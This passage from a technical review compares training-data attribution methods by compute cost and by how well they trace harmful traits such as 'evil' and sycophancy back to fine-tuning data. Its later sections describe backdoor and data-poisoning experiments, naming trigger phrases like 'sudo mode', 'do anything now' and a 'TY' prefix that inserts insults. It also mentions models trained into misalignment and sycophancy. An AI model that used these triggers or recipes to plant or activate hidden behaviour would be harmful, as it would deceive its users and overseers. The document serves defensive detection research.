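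The size of the error signal matters as well as its direction. If the model already refuses with probability 0.98, the error signals become (−0.98, 0.98) for the compliant example and (0.02, −0.02) for the refusal. The compliant example's gradient is then 49 times as long, because the model has almost nothing to learn from a refusal it already predicts. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) describes a case where this weighting is exact. If a classifier's last layer is linear and trained with a penalty on large weights, its output on a test case is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its similarity to the test case multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the model's error on that example, so an example the model fits perfectly contributes nothing, however similar it is.

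Including the error signal can introduce its own bias, because the dot product of two error signals treats synonyms as unrelated words. Ran and colleagues used the output-layer product to rank seven sentences for the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." A sentence about cat food and blanket orders came fifth, and the paraphrase "Feline dozing on coverlet" came sixth. When they converted the error signals to word embeddings, vectors that are similar for words with similar meanings, the paraphrase rose to fourth and the cat food sentence fell to sixth.

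Reading activations over the response partly solves the problem with shared prompts. The hidden states differ there because the model has processed "Sure, first find a blank form" in one case and "Sorry, I can't help" in the other. But averaging over the whole text can hide much of this difference. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens and each response has 10. If the average prompt activation and the two average response activations all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the averages over the full texts still have a cosine similarity of 0.9. This is a good reason to average over the response only, as Sun and Zhang do.

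This only partly fixes the problem because activations over the response reflect what the response contains, not what the model would have predicted instead. They may show that a refusal differs from a harmful test answer, but not that training on the refusal would make the harmful answer less likely. RepT, a method from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), recovers some of the missing information by combining the hidden state with a gradient with respect to the activations.

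### Concept Influence

As the quantity of interest in the influence function, Kowal and colleagues use the activation along a concept direction, v · a(x_test), where x_test is a test text. Concept Influence is then:

Concept Influence(z) = −∇(v · a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. A positive score means that upweighting z in training would raise the activation along v. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general influence formula but omit it from their definition of Concept Influence. Keeping it makes the later steps easier to follow.

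Using a concept direction as the target is meant to separate the trait from the details of one answer. A harmful answer about forged prescriptions also mentions pharmacies, so an ordinary influence function may give high scores to harmless texts about pharmacies. With a concept direction, the words of the answer matter less, but they still have some effect because the test text determines how each weight affects the activation. Kowal and colleagues take the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge rated highest for the trait and average the gradients over several of them.

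The definition assumes that v represents the same trait before and after fine-tuning. The earlier *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) avoided this assumption by fitting new probes after retraining. Konz and colleagues first fitted probes for "snake" to a hidden layer of an image classifier and traced the probes' outputs to the classifier's training images. When they deleted the 10,000 highest-ranked images and retrained the classifier, new probes detected snakes as well as before. They conclude that concept learning is spread over many examples. But the test was lenient, because the new probes could use any direction that separated snakes from other images. Kowal and colleagues keep v fixed, so their score could miss a trait that had moved to a different direction.

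### Removing the curvature and the kernel

The first approximation replaces the Hessian H with the identity matrix:

score ≈ −∇(v · a(x_test)) · ∇L(z)

This assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. The assumption can reverse a ranking, as it did for examples A and B in the two-weight case. Like each term in TracIn's sum, the result estimates the effect of a single training step, up to a factor of the step size.

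The next step rewrites the score in terms of activations. Let J_test be the matrix of derivatives of the test text's activation with respect to the weights, with one row per coordinate of the activation and one column per weight. Let J_train be the same for the training example, and let ∇ₐL(z) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. By the chain rule:

score ≈ −vᵀ M ∇ₐL(z), where M = J_test J_trainᵀ

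Kowal and colleagues call M the cross-input kernel. Its entry in row i and column j describes how much a push on coordinate j during training on z moves coordinate i on the test text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a kernel of the same form, also with a minus sign in front, to describe how a training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another. According to the paper, computing such a kernel directly is infeasible for a model with 7 billion weights.

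This step would be exact if each text had only one activation vector at the chosen layer. In a transformer, each token has its own, and the loss depends on all of them. Grant and colleagues show that the exact version is a sum over tokens, with a separate kernel for each pair of positions. Weights in layers after the chosen one drop out because they can't affect its activations.

Kowal and colleagues then set M to the identity matrix:

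score ≈ −v · ∇ₐL(z)

This assumes that shifting one coordinate during training shifts the same coordinate on the test text by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Since x_test appeared only in M, the formula no longer depends on it, so the ranking is the same whether the harm shows up in chat or in code.

Suppose training changes only the weights of a single linear layer, and a is that layer's output. Then M equals the identity matrix multiplied by h_test · h_train, the similarity of the two inputs. A push on one coordinate moves only that coordinate, but the size of the effect depends on how similar the inputs are. Setting M to the identity, as the projection scores do, therefore discards the input similarity, which RepSim measures, and keeps the error signal, which RepSim leaves out.

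When training also changes earlier layers, M can have nonzero entries off the diagonal. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, the concept direction is v = (1, 0), and the training signal, −∇ₐL(z), is (0, 1). M has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The projection v · (0, 1) is 0, so the example appears irrelevant. But multiplying the training signal by the kernel M gives (0.8, 1), so the score with the kernel is 0.8. Suppose a second example has the same kernel and a training signal of (1, −1). Its projection is 1, but its score with the kernel is only 0.2, so the projection ranks the two examples in the wrong order.

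The first coordinate could represent malice in conversation and the second carelessness in code. Training on careless code would directly push only the second, but it would also raise the first because some weights affect both. Projections could fail for this reason when the training data and the harmful behaviour are in different domains. The example doesn't prove that they do, since the 0.8 is invented and the kernels of real models could look quite different.

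Grant and colleagues provide some evidence about real models. They took one training step on each of 100 "evil" texts and measured how the activations changed on the same text, which should be the most favourable case for the identity assumption. The change had a positive cosine similarity with the training signal, but the two were not equivalent. The signal still contained useful information. When they added the "evil" direction to the activations during the training step, which reverses the signal along that direction, the activations moved away from "evil" for all 100 texts at two of the three layers examined, and for 88 texts at the third.

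They also tested whether a model can learn the "evil" trait without the component of the signal along v. While fine-tuning the model on malicious data, they removed this component at every layer and token, which makes v · ∇ₐL(z) zero for every example. The model still reached an "evil" score of 89.6 out of 100, compared with 90.0 in normal training. Evidently the trait can arise through other components of the signal, as it could if M had large off-diagonal entries. Similarly, the signal in their sycophancy data initially pointed slightly away from the sycophancy direction, but training on those data made the model highly sycophantic.

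The component can still have a large effect. Forcing it to point away from "evil" reduced the score from 90.0 to 0.5, and forcing it towards "evil" on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, though the model's answers became much less coherent. A projection could also rank examples well without measuring how they do harm. If malicious examples usually have larger components along v than harmless ones, the component identifies them even if removing it would not stop the model from learning the trait.

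### From gradients to activations

Computing ∇ₐL(z) still requires a backward pass through part of the model. To avoid this, Kowal and colleagues replace the gradient with the difference between two activations:

−∇ₐL(z) ∝ a(x, y) − a(x, y′)

Their version has no minus sign on the left, but it needs one for the two sides to point the same way, because training moves activations approximately along the negative gradient. Without it, the examples that push the model furthest towards the trait would have the lowest gradient scores. Projection Difference has the right sign, because it is positive when the training response lies further along v than the model's own response.

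Kowal and colleagues justify the swap by arguing that a large gradient corresponds to a large difference between what the model does and what the training example demonstrates. They don't measure how closely the two agree, but a result by Ran and colleagues makes the idea more plausible. At the output layer, the negative gradient with respect to the final hidden state exactly equals the embedding of the training word minus the probability-weighted average embedding of the model's predictions. For example, suppose "Sure" has the embedding (1, 0) and "Sorry" has (0, 1), and the model predicts "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with 0.1. The average is (0.1, 0.9). If the training word is "Sure", the negative gradient is (0.9, −0.9), which points from the model's prediction towards the demonstrated word.

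Projection Difference has the same form, but it compares hidden states from an intermediate layer instead of word embeddings, and whole responses instead of next-word predictions. After a few words, the training response and the model's own response may have little in common. Part of the difference in their activations then comes from length, format or subject matter, and has little to do with what the model would learn. The swap also assumes that the constant of proportionality is about the same for every example. If it varies a lot, the rankings can differ even when every activation difference points in the right direction.

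The last step drops the model's own response, which leaves Vector Filter:

score ≈ v · a(x, y)

This preserves the ranking if the model's own responses have about the same projection for every prompt, but they often don't, because some prompts draw out a trait more than others. Suppose one training example asks for a villain's monologue. The training response has a projection of 5, and so does the monologue the model would have written anyway. Another example asks about a missed insulin dose. The training response gives dangerous advice and has a projection of 3, while the model's own response would have been careful, with a projection of −2. Projection Difference gives the monologue 0 and the medical advice 5. Vector Filter gives them 5 and 3, so it ranks the monologue first, although training on it would change the model very little.

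Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that Vector Filter can give high scores to data that resemble what the model already produces. This problem is probably most serious for traits that the model already shows. When they filtered data for sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on two datasets, and they suggest this may be because the model was somewhat sycophantic from the start. If the original model almost never shows a trait, its own responses probably vary less along v, so leaving them out of the score should reduce accuracy less.

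## How much cheaper are the representation-based scores?

Computing a gradient takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as computing the activations that Vector Filter needs. Measured gaps between gradient-based and representation-based methods range from none to over 300-fold. Most of this variation comes from how a method handles curvature and gradient size.

### Counting operations

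Computing activations requires a forward pass over the text. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this pass takes about 2 operations per weight per token. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights. These two calculations each take about 2 more operations per weight per token, for a total of about 6.

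For ten thousand conversations of 500 tokens each and a model with 7 billion weights, the forward passes take 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish them in about 3 minutes and would need about 9 minutes for the gradients, so neither computation is much of an obstacle.

The ratio varies somewhat with the method. With LoRA, the backward pass can skip the gradients of the original weights, so the total falls to about 4. A forward pass can also stop at the layer whose activations the score uses, which for Goodfire's probe is layer 20 of 32. Projection Difference is slower than Vector Filter because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently than processing a finished text.

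Memory is a bigger problem for gradient-based attribution than arithmetic. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch, but attribution needs a separate gradient for each example. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that one gradient of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so only a few fit on a GPU alongside the model. Batches this small leave much of the GPU idle.

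*Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that a full gradient of Llama-2-7B takes 25.1 GB at 32 bits per number. One activation vector from the same model has 4,096 numbers and takes 16 KB, about 1.6 million times less. For the 378,000 preference pairs in Goodfire's study, storing one full gradient per pair would take about 9.5 million GB, while storing one activation vector for each would take about 6 GB.

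### Measured gaps

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples from one of their emergent misalignment datasets. Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142, influence functions 1,161 and Concept Influence 1,170. Influence functions therefore took 20 times as long as Vector Filter, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The ratio is so far above 3 presumably because the software has to compute and process a separate gradient for each example.

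Goodfire's probe took about 12 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU) to score its preference pairs, which cost about $30 at $2.50 per hour. The gradient-based comparison, an adaptation of LESS, took 128 H100-hours, or $320, and having the language model GPT-5-mini judge the data cost $500. Part of the gap between the probe and LESS arises because LESS collects gradients at several checkpoints. With four checkpoints, and a LoRA gradient taking twice as much compute as a forward pass, the expected gap is already eightfold.

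These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. Goodfire started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each of two checkpoints, with and without a distractor, for a total of 3.2 million responses. GPT-5-mini scored all of them, and only 150 prompts showed the behaviour cleanly enough to use. Scoring 756,000 responses to judge the preference data cost $500, so at the same price per response, the search for prompts would have cost about $2,100. The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts as its test cases, so this expense doesn't change which of the two is cheaper. But it makes the tenfold difference much less important, and a developer who first has to find suitable prompts might find the language-model judge cheapest.

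*Where Did It Go Wrong?* times several methods on a harmful-data task, using a single H100. Its own method, RepT, uses activation gradients, so it needs a backward pass, but only down to the chosen layer. The table gives the times in hours.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | Llama-2-70B, LoRA | Llama-2-7B, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20.11 | out of memory | out of memory |
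| DataInf | 10.28 | out of memory | out of memory |
| TracIn, normalised gradients | 0.52 | 5.14 | out of memory |
| LESS | 0.56 | 4.76 | 140 |
| RepT | 0.37 | 4.97 | 0.43 |

For the 7B model with LoRA, the influence function took almost 20 hours longer than RepT, but TracIn took only 9 minutes longer. TracIn uses gradients without a curvature correction, so the correction accounts for about 99 per cent of the influence function's extra time. A faster curvature method such as EK-FAC might reduce that time. LESS was also fast, because its partial correction through the Adam optimiser adds little work. On the 70B model, it was slightly faster than RepT.

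When training adjusts all the weights, however, LESS took 140 hours, about 325 times as long as RepT. The main reason is probably gradient compression. LESS multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to 8,192 numbers, which takes about 16,000 operations per weight, compared with 1,200 to compute the gradient of a 200-token example. The matrix would also have about 5 × 10¹³ entries, too many to store, so the software has to regenerate them as it runs. With LoRA, the gradient in this experiment has only about 2 million entries instead of 6.7 billion, and compressing it takes very little time.

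### Why random projection works

Compressing gradients this way is worthwhile because it roughly preserves their dot products. Let g and g′ be two gradients with n entries each, and let P be a matrix with k rows and n columns, filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/k. Then, on average over the choice of P:

(Pg) · (Pg′) = g · g′

If both gradients have length 1 and cosine similarity s, and the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the error is √((1 + s²)/k). This standard deviation doesn't depend on n, so a model with more weights doesn't need longer compressed gradients. For k = 8,192 and unrelated gradients, the typical error is 0.011, which is small enough to tell a similarity of 0.10 from one of 0.05, but not 0.010 from 0.005. The largest errors grow with the size of the dataset, and among 378,000 unrelated examples, the highest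 score would be about 0.05 by chance alone.

This guarantee covers plain dot products, not influence functions, which also need the inverse of the curvature matrix. Choe and colleagues offer a separate argument for those. They split each gradient into components along the directions eᵢ in which the Hessian has curvature λᵢ, and write the size of each component as cᵢ√λᵢ. With damping λ, the influence score becomes:

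score = Σᵢ [λᵢ / (λᵢ + λ)] · cᵢ · cᵢ′

The coefficients cᵢ are of similar size in all directions, because the curvature is large where the gradients are large. A direction's contribution to the score therefore depends mainly on the fraction in brackets, which is 0.99 when the curvature is 100 times λ and 0.01 when it is a hundredth of λ. Damping already removes most of the contribution of low-curvature directions, so a projection that drops them entirely should change the score little.

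The argument supports a projection that keeps the high-curvature directions, but a random projection doesn't select directions by curvature. Choe and colleagues also tried a projection that keeps the directions with the highest curvature, as estimated by K-FAC. It beat random projection on two image tasks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2, which they attribute to their simplified implementation for that type of network. They used random projection for their large language models, so the theory only partly justifies the method they used there.

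### Storing gradients compactly

LoGra (Choe et al.) computes a compressed gradient directly, without computing the full gradient. It multiplies each token's input activation and error signal by separate small random matrices and combines the results. For a model with 8 billion weights and about 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient, the random matrices take up 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a single large matrix.

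Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC can't store the full gradients, so it recomputes them for every batch of queries (the test cases whose influential training examples we want to find). They estimate that 256 queries would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU and cost about $45,000 at $4 per hour. LoGra processed up to 4,696 tokens per second in its initial pass. At that rate, the whole dataset takes 59 hours, after which LoGra could answer the same 256 queries in under two hours.

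The reported 6,500-fold speedup covers only the second stage. Including LoGra's initial pass reduces the speedup for these 256 queries to about 185-fold, which still excludes EK-FAC's own preparation. The stored gradients take up 3.5 TB, which costs about $75 a month at the storage price Choe and colleagues give.

When gradients are stored on disk, reading them becomes the bottleneck. On GPT2-small, *LoRIF* found that a LoGra query batch took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of which was spent loading gradients. LoRIF stores less by approximating each layer's compressed gradient, which is a small matrix, as the product of two vectors. A 32 × 32 matrix then needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. This cut the batch time to 11 seconds, and a more compact curvature estimate cut it further to 7.

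The approximation is crude, capturing only 31 to 39 per cent of the squared size of OLMo-3-7B's gradients, depending on the type of layer. But it frees up space for larger matrices, which improved accuracy more than a closer approximation did for the same amount of storage. With 2.2 million training examples, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy. RepSim needed 17 GiB and 7 seconds but was much less accurate on this test.

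LoRIF doesn't speed up the initial gradient pass, which took about 68 hours on one H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory), or about 32,000 examples per hour. Goodfire's probe, also on a 7B model, processed 31,500 preference pairs per hour, or 63,000 responses. The comparison is rough because the texts may differ in length, but it suggests that an efficient gradient pass takes only about twice as long as a pass that reads activations. That is close to the ratio expected from the operation count, and much less than the 10-fold and 20-fold gaps that Goodfire and Kowal and colleagues measured.

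### Smaller models and fewer layers

Computing the gradients on a smaller model also reduces computation. The number of operations in a pass is proportional to the number of weights, so a model with 0.6 billion weights needs about a twelfth as many as one with 7 billion. The small model's gradients must still rank the examples in roughly the same order as the large model's, so Chen, Qi and colleagues build proxy models to preserve influence scores.

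*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead used an ordinary small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to choose data for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, stores compressed gradients as LoRIF does but drops the curvature correction. It also computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the groups of layers that make up a language model. The backward pass starts at the end of the model, so it can stop after those four.

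Qwen 3 0.6B has 28 blocks. Confining the backward pass to four of them reduces it from 4 operations per weight per token to about 0.6. Including the forward pass, the total falls from 6 to 2.6, which is about 30 per cent more than the forward pass alone. Reddy and colleagues report a speedup of 92 per cent over the version that uses every block, which fits this estimate reasonably well if it means 1.92 times the speed. The shorter backward pass also saves memory, which allows larger batches.

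They chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. Two blocks gave a ROC-AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The size of the compressed gradients had little effect on speed or accuracy. Reading only the start of each example saved time, but they considered it risky for longer documents. Shrinking the model that computes the gradients reduced accuracy too much. These tests used maths, so four blocks may not be the best choice for tracing harmful behaviour.

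SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100s. That is about 115,000 examples per H100-hour, compared with 31,500 pairs for Goodfire's probe. At Goodfire's price, the run would cost about $20. So a gradient-based method can be cheaper than a probe, but this one was cheaper because its 0.6B model was about twelve times smaller than Goodfire's. Allowing for model size, Goodfire's probe did about three times as much work per H100-hour, or six times counting both responses in each pair. A probe on the 0.6B model would presumably have been cheaper still.

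Using a small model has its own risk. When Reddy and colleagues computed one model's gradients on another model's harmful responses, the results held up for one pairing but not when the two models swapped roles.

### Training an encoder to predict influence

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, a method that does most of its computation in a separate training stage. Its text encoder has 30 million weights and turns each example into 384 numbers. AirRep trains this encoder on the measured effects of training data, whereas ordinary text encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together.

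To obtain those measurements, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B 10,000 times, each time on a different set of 1,000 examples, and recorded each model's loss on test examples. The encoder then learned to predict, for two training sets and a test example, which set would give the lower loss. For a test example x and a training set S, the prediction is:

score(x, S) = e(x) · Σᵢ αᵢ e(zᵢ)

Here e is the encoder's output, and the weights αᵢ are proportional to exp(|e(x) · e(zᵢ)|) and sum to 1. Examples whose dot product with x is large, whether positive or negative, therefore count for more. In a set of two examples whose dot products with x are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. So, unlike in most attribution methods, a group's score is not the sum of its examples' separate scores.

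Once trained, AirRep runs about 80 times faster than the gradient-based methods in the comparison and needs about a fiftieth of the storage, with similar or better accuracy. Most of the speedup comes from its smaller encoder, which has about a seventeenth as many weights as the language model and needs no backward pass. Based on operation counts alone, AirRep should be about 50 times faster.

The training stage takes a lot of compute, though. The 10,000 runs each made two passes over 1,000 examples, for a total of 20 million training steps on single examples, equivalent to 60 million forward passes. Testing each model on 10,000 examples took another 100 million forward passes. If all the texts are about equally long, the same compute could calculate gradients for 53 million examples with the same 0.5B model, or just under 4 million with a 7B model.

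Sun and colleagues argue that later use of the encoder saves enough compute to make up for this initial computation, and they report that the encoder also works on new tasks and models. Such savings seem plausible for an organisation that screens many large datasets. For a single dataset of ten thousand conversations, computing the gradients would take far less compute.

### Repeated queries and extra checkpoints

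The total compute time also depends on the number of queries. EK-FAC must go through the training data again for every batch of queries, so Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients to fit more of them into each pass. Methods that store training gradients process the training data only once. For OLMo-3-7B, 100 batches of 1,000 queries would add about 22 hours to LoGra's initial 68. With LoRIF's more compact storage, they would add only about one hour.

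Stored activations are even easier to reuse. A developer who has screened a dataset for "evil" can screen it for sycophancy by taking dot products with a new concept direction, if the same layer works for both traits. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest reusing stored gradients by comparing them with a new set of undesirable responses. A language-model judge has to process the data again for each new trait. However, stored vectors come from one version of the model, and further training may make them out of date.

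Some methods also need a fine-tuned model, so a developer screening data before training would have to fine-tune a model on at least some of that data. One pass of fine-tuning takes about as many operations as computing the gradients once, so a pass over the full dataset roughly doubles the computation. LESS reduces this by training on a sample. Goodfire's version made four passes over 5 per cent of the data. Vector Filter and Projection Difference skip this step because they need only the original model.

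Some probes require the model to be fine-tuned first. Goodfire built its probe from the difference between responses before and after preference training, so it needed the trained model as well as the original. SimpleLoRIF screened Tulu 3 without fine-tuning a model first, but on insecure code it found a clear signal only in models that had already become misaligned. A developer investigating a model that has already misbehaved needs no extra training run, because the fine-tuned model already exists.

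## Which methods find harmful examples planted in the data?

In most published tests with planted harmful data, representation-based scores find the planted examples more reliably than gradient-based scores and use less compute. The gap in reliability is sometimes very large, but it shrinks when the clean data include harmless examples that resemble the planted ones. It is also weaker evidence about influence than it first appears.

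### Twenty harmful examples among 250

Li and colleagues (2024) took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and had TinyLlama, a small model without safety training, write the harmful answers. They mixed these examples with up to 230 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the mixture. Each method then ranked the training examples for new harmful requests.

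With 20 harmful examples among 250, RepSim's top match was harmful 97.7 per cent of the time on Llama and 96.0 per cent on Mistral. For the influence methods (LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient dot products), the figure was between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent on Llama and between 10 and 21 per cent on Mistral. A random pick would be harmful 8 per cent of the time. When half the data were harmful, the influence methods did much better, at 82 to 95 per cent.

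A rate of 0.1 per cent is too far below chance to be noise. A single ordinary example with a very large gradient may have ranked first for nearly every request. A larger pool of ordinary examples is more likely to contain such an outlier, which would fit the drop from the half-and-half mixture. For the request about insider trading that Li and colleagues print, LiSSA and the plain dot product both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. DataInf ranked tips on recycling paper first. RepSim ranked first a set of instructions for identity theft, whose prompt, like the request, began by asking for step-by-step instructions.

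RepSim appears weaker further down the ranking. Li and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the 20 harmful examples that appears in the top 20. RepSim's coverage was 51 per cent on Llama and 16 per cent on Mistral, compared with 10 to 14 per cent for the influence methods. A developer who deleted the top 20 for one request on Mistral would remove about three harmful examples and 17 harmless ones. Perhaps each request has one or two close matches in the data, followed in the ranking by harmless texts with a similar format. Combining the rankings from many requests might find more harmful examples, since different requests should have different close matches.

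### Classes and triggers

Li and colleagues ran two other kinds of test. In class attribution, the training data fall into known groups, and a match is correct if it comes from the same group as the test case. RepSim's top match was correct 88 to 92 per cent of the time on sentences expressing five emotions, and always correct on ten kinds of sentence transformation, such as reversing the word order. The influence methods scored 27 to 44 per cent on the emotions and 14 to 54 per cent on the transformations. On ten kinds of arithmetic problem, however, the influence methods scored 94 to 99 per cent. Each kind of problem uses one fixed template with different numbers, so almost any measure of similarity should work.

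A backdoor is a phrase that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests that ended in a phrase such as "sudo mode" and refuse them otherwise. With one phrase, the influence methods' top match had the right phrase 72 to 82 per cent of the time. With five phrases, that fell to between 16 and 43 per cent, while RepSim stayed at 96 per cent or above.

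The scoring in the five-phrase test is debatable. If the test case contains "sudo mode", ranking an example with "do anything now" highly counts as a mistake. But both examples teach the model to answer harmful requests, and training on one may well make the model more compliant with the other, so the high ranking might correctly reflect the example's influence. The answers also differ in style from phrase to phrase (one set begins "Sure daddy!"), which gives similarity scores another feature for identifying the right group.

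### RepT joins a hidden state to a gradient

The same research group went on to develop RepT, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. It describes each example z by a signature made of two vectors placed end to end:

s(z) = [h(z), g(z)]

Here h(z) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the training example and the test case. RepT chooses the layer by comparing the activations of neighbouring layers on a small sample and picking the point where they differ most. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one.

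RepT is a hybrid of representation-based and gradient-based methods. Like RepSim, it compares vectors in activation space and needs no gradient with respect to the weights. However, it needs a backward pass to compute g(z), which contains information that RepSim lacks about how the activation should change to make the training answer more likely. When two examples share a prompt, only g(z) can be used to distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal.

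How much the gradient affects RepT's score depends on its length relative to the hidden state, because the formula doesn't rescale the two vectors. Suppose two examples share a prompt and their gradients are at right angles. If the hidden state and the gradient are equally long, the score is 0.5. If the gradient is only a tenth as long, the score is 0.99, and the gradient hardly matters. In an ablation test on harmful data, the two vectors together outperformed either alone, so both evidently contribute in practice. The main comparisons don't include RepSim, though, so it's hard to know how much RepT improves on it.

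The tests used Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The harmful-data test had 250 harmful examples planted among 4,750 clean ones. The backdoor test used 5,000 ordinary prompts, 250 of which had the prefix "TY" added and an insult inserted into their answers. The false-fact tests mixed 100 wrong statements with 900 clean examples. One set gave sodium's symbol, Na, wherever the answer should have been silver, and the other replaced Canada with Korea.

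The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, computed by averaging the precision at the rank of each planted example. If two planted examples rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the area is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of planted examples in the data. The table gives the range over the three models.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False facts |
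|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.25–0.51 |
| TracIn, normalised gradients | 0.33–0.59 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.34–0.62 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.54–0.74 |
| LoGra | 0.05–0.21 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.40–0.75 |
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.41–0.66 |
| DataInf | 0.02–0.14 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

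On harmful answers, rescaling TracIn's gradients to a common length at least doubled its score on every model. On Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful examples in its top ten rose from 4 to 64 per cent. LESS did better, with 90 to 98 per cent of its top ten harmful. But its top 250 contained only 60 to 73 of the 250 harmful examples, whereas RepT's contained at least 241. So LESS could help an investigator find some harmful examples, but removing its top 250 would leave most of them in the data.

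The gradient methods rank differently when the planted examples are false facts. Plain TracIn beat both the normalised version and LESS in all six comparisons, and influence functions beat LESS in five. The bias towards short answers probably explains much of this. The false statements printed in the paper are single sentences, while typical Alpaca answers are longer, so a method that favours short answers would find the planted ones partly because of their length. Harmful answers tend to be long lists of steps, which the same bias makes harder to find. If this explanation is right, the ranking of gradient methods in these tests depends partly on the length of the planted text.

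Every gradient method was close to random at finding the backdoor examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* attributes this to the clean and poisoned examples having similar kinds of prompts and answers. Another likely reason is that the insult is only a few words in a longer answer, so it contributes little to a gradient averaged over all the tokens. RepT uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model has already processed the trigger.

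RepT's advantage also held in larger runs. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-70B with LoRA, 98.5 per cent of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38 per cent for LESS. When they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.8 and 28 per cent. However, the paper gives two very different scores for LESS on Llama-2-7B with LoRA: 42.5 per cent in the main results and 85.1 per cent in the comparison of model sizes. It doesn't explain the difference, so the exact size of the gap between RepT and LESS seems unreliable.

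### DATE-LM and safe look-alikes

DATE-LM (Jiao et al., NeurIPS 2025) is a common benchmark for attribution methods. Its toxicity and bias filtering task is harder than the tests above because the planted examples make up less than 1 per cent of the data. Jiao and colleagues planted 97 examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench, three public collections of unsafe conversations, among 10,000 ordinary chats. They fine-tuned three models and gave each method 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples from the same collection as test cases. Each training example's score is averaged over those test cases.

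A second version of the task adds 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, such as toxic prompts followed by refusals. Developers include examples like these in real training data to make models safer, so a method that flags them could do damage. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve without and with the look-alikes.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
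| RepSim | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.58, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.33 | not run |
| DataInf | 0.56, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.30 | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.52, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.23 |

Without look-alikes, RepSim led by a large margin only on the 8B model. LESS was slightly ahead on Pythia-1B, and on JailbreakBench every gradient method scored almost 1 on both small models. Jiao and colleagues suggest that JailbreakBench is easy because its format is highly regular.

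Adding the look-alikes hurt almost every method, and RepSim on the 8B model lost the most. This is expected of a score that leaves out the error signal, which in principle separates a refusal from a harmful answer to the same prompt. The XSTest-response results fit this explanation. On the 8B model, the look-alikes lowered RepSim's score from 0.999 to 0.638 but raised the score of gradient cosine similarity from 0.603 to 0.703. With the look-alikes present, gradient cosine similarity beat RepSim on this collection for all three models. The JailbreakBench results contradict the explanation. LESS has access to the error signal, but its score on the 8B model fell from 0.767 to 0.114. That drop was far steeper than RepSim's, so access to the error signal evidently doesn't guarantee that a method uses it well.

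The look-alikes barely affected content classifiers' scores. Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, scored 0.83 without them and 0.82 with them, although it uses no information about the fine-tuned model. On DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards*, which accept submissions from other researchers, RepSim on Llama-3.1-8B ranks first for the plain task and Wildguard ranks second. With look-alikes, Wildguard ranks first, another classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, ranks second, and the best attribution entry is RepSim on Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.597. Apart from one dummy entry, both rankings contain only results from the original paper, so they don't show how newer methods such as RepT would do.

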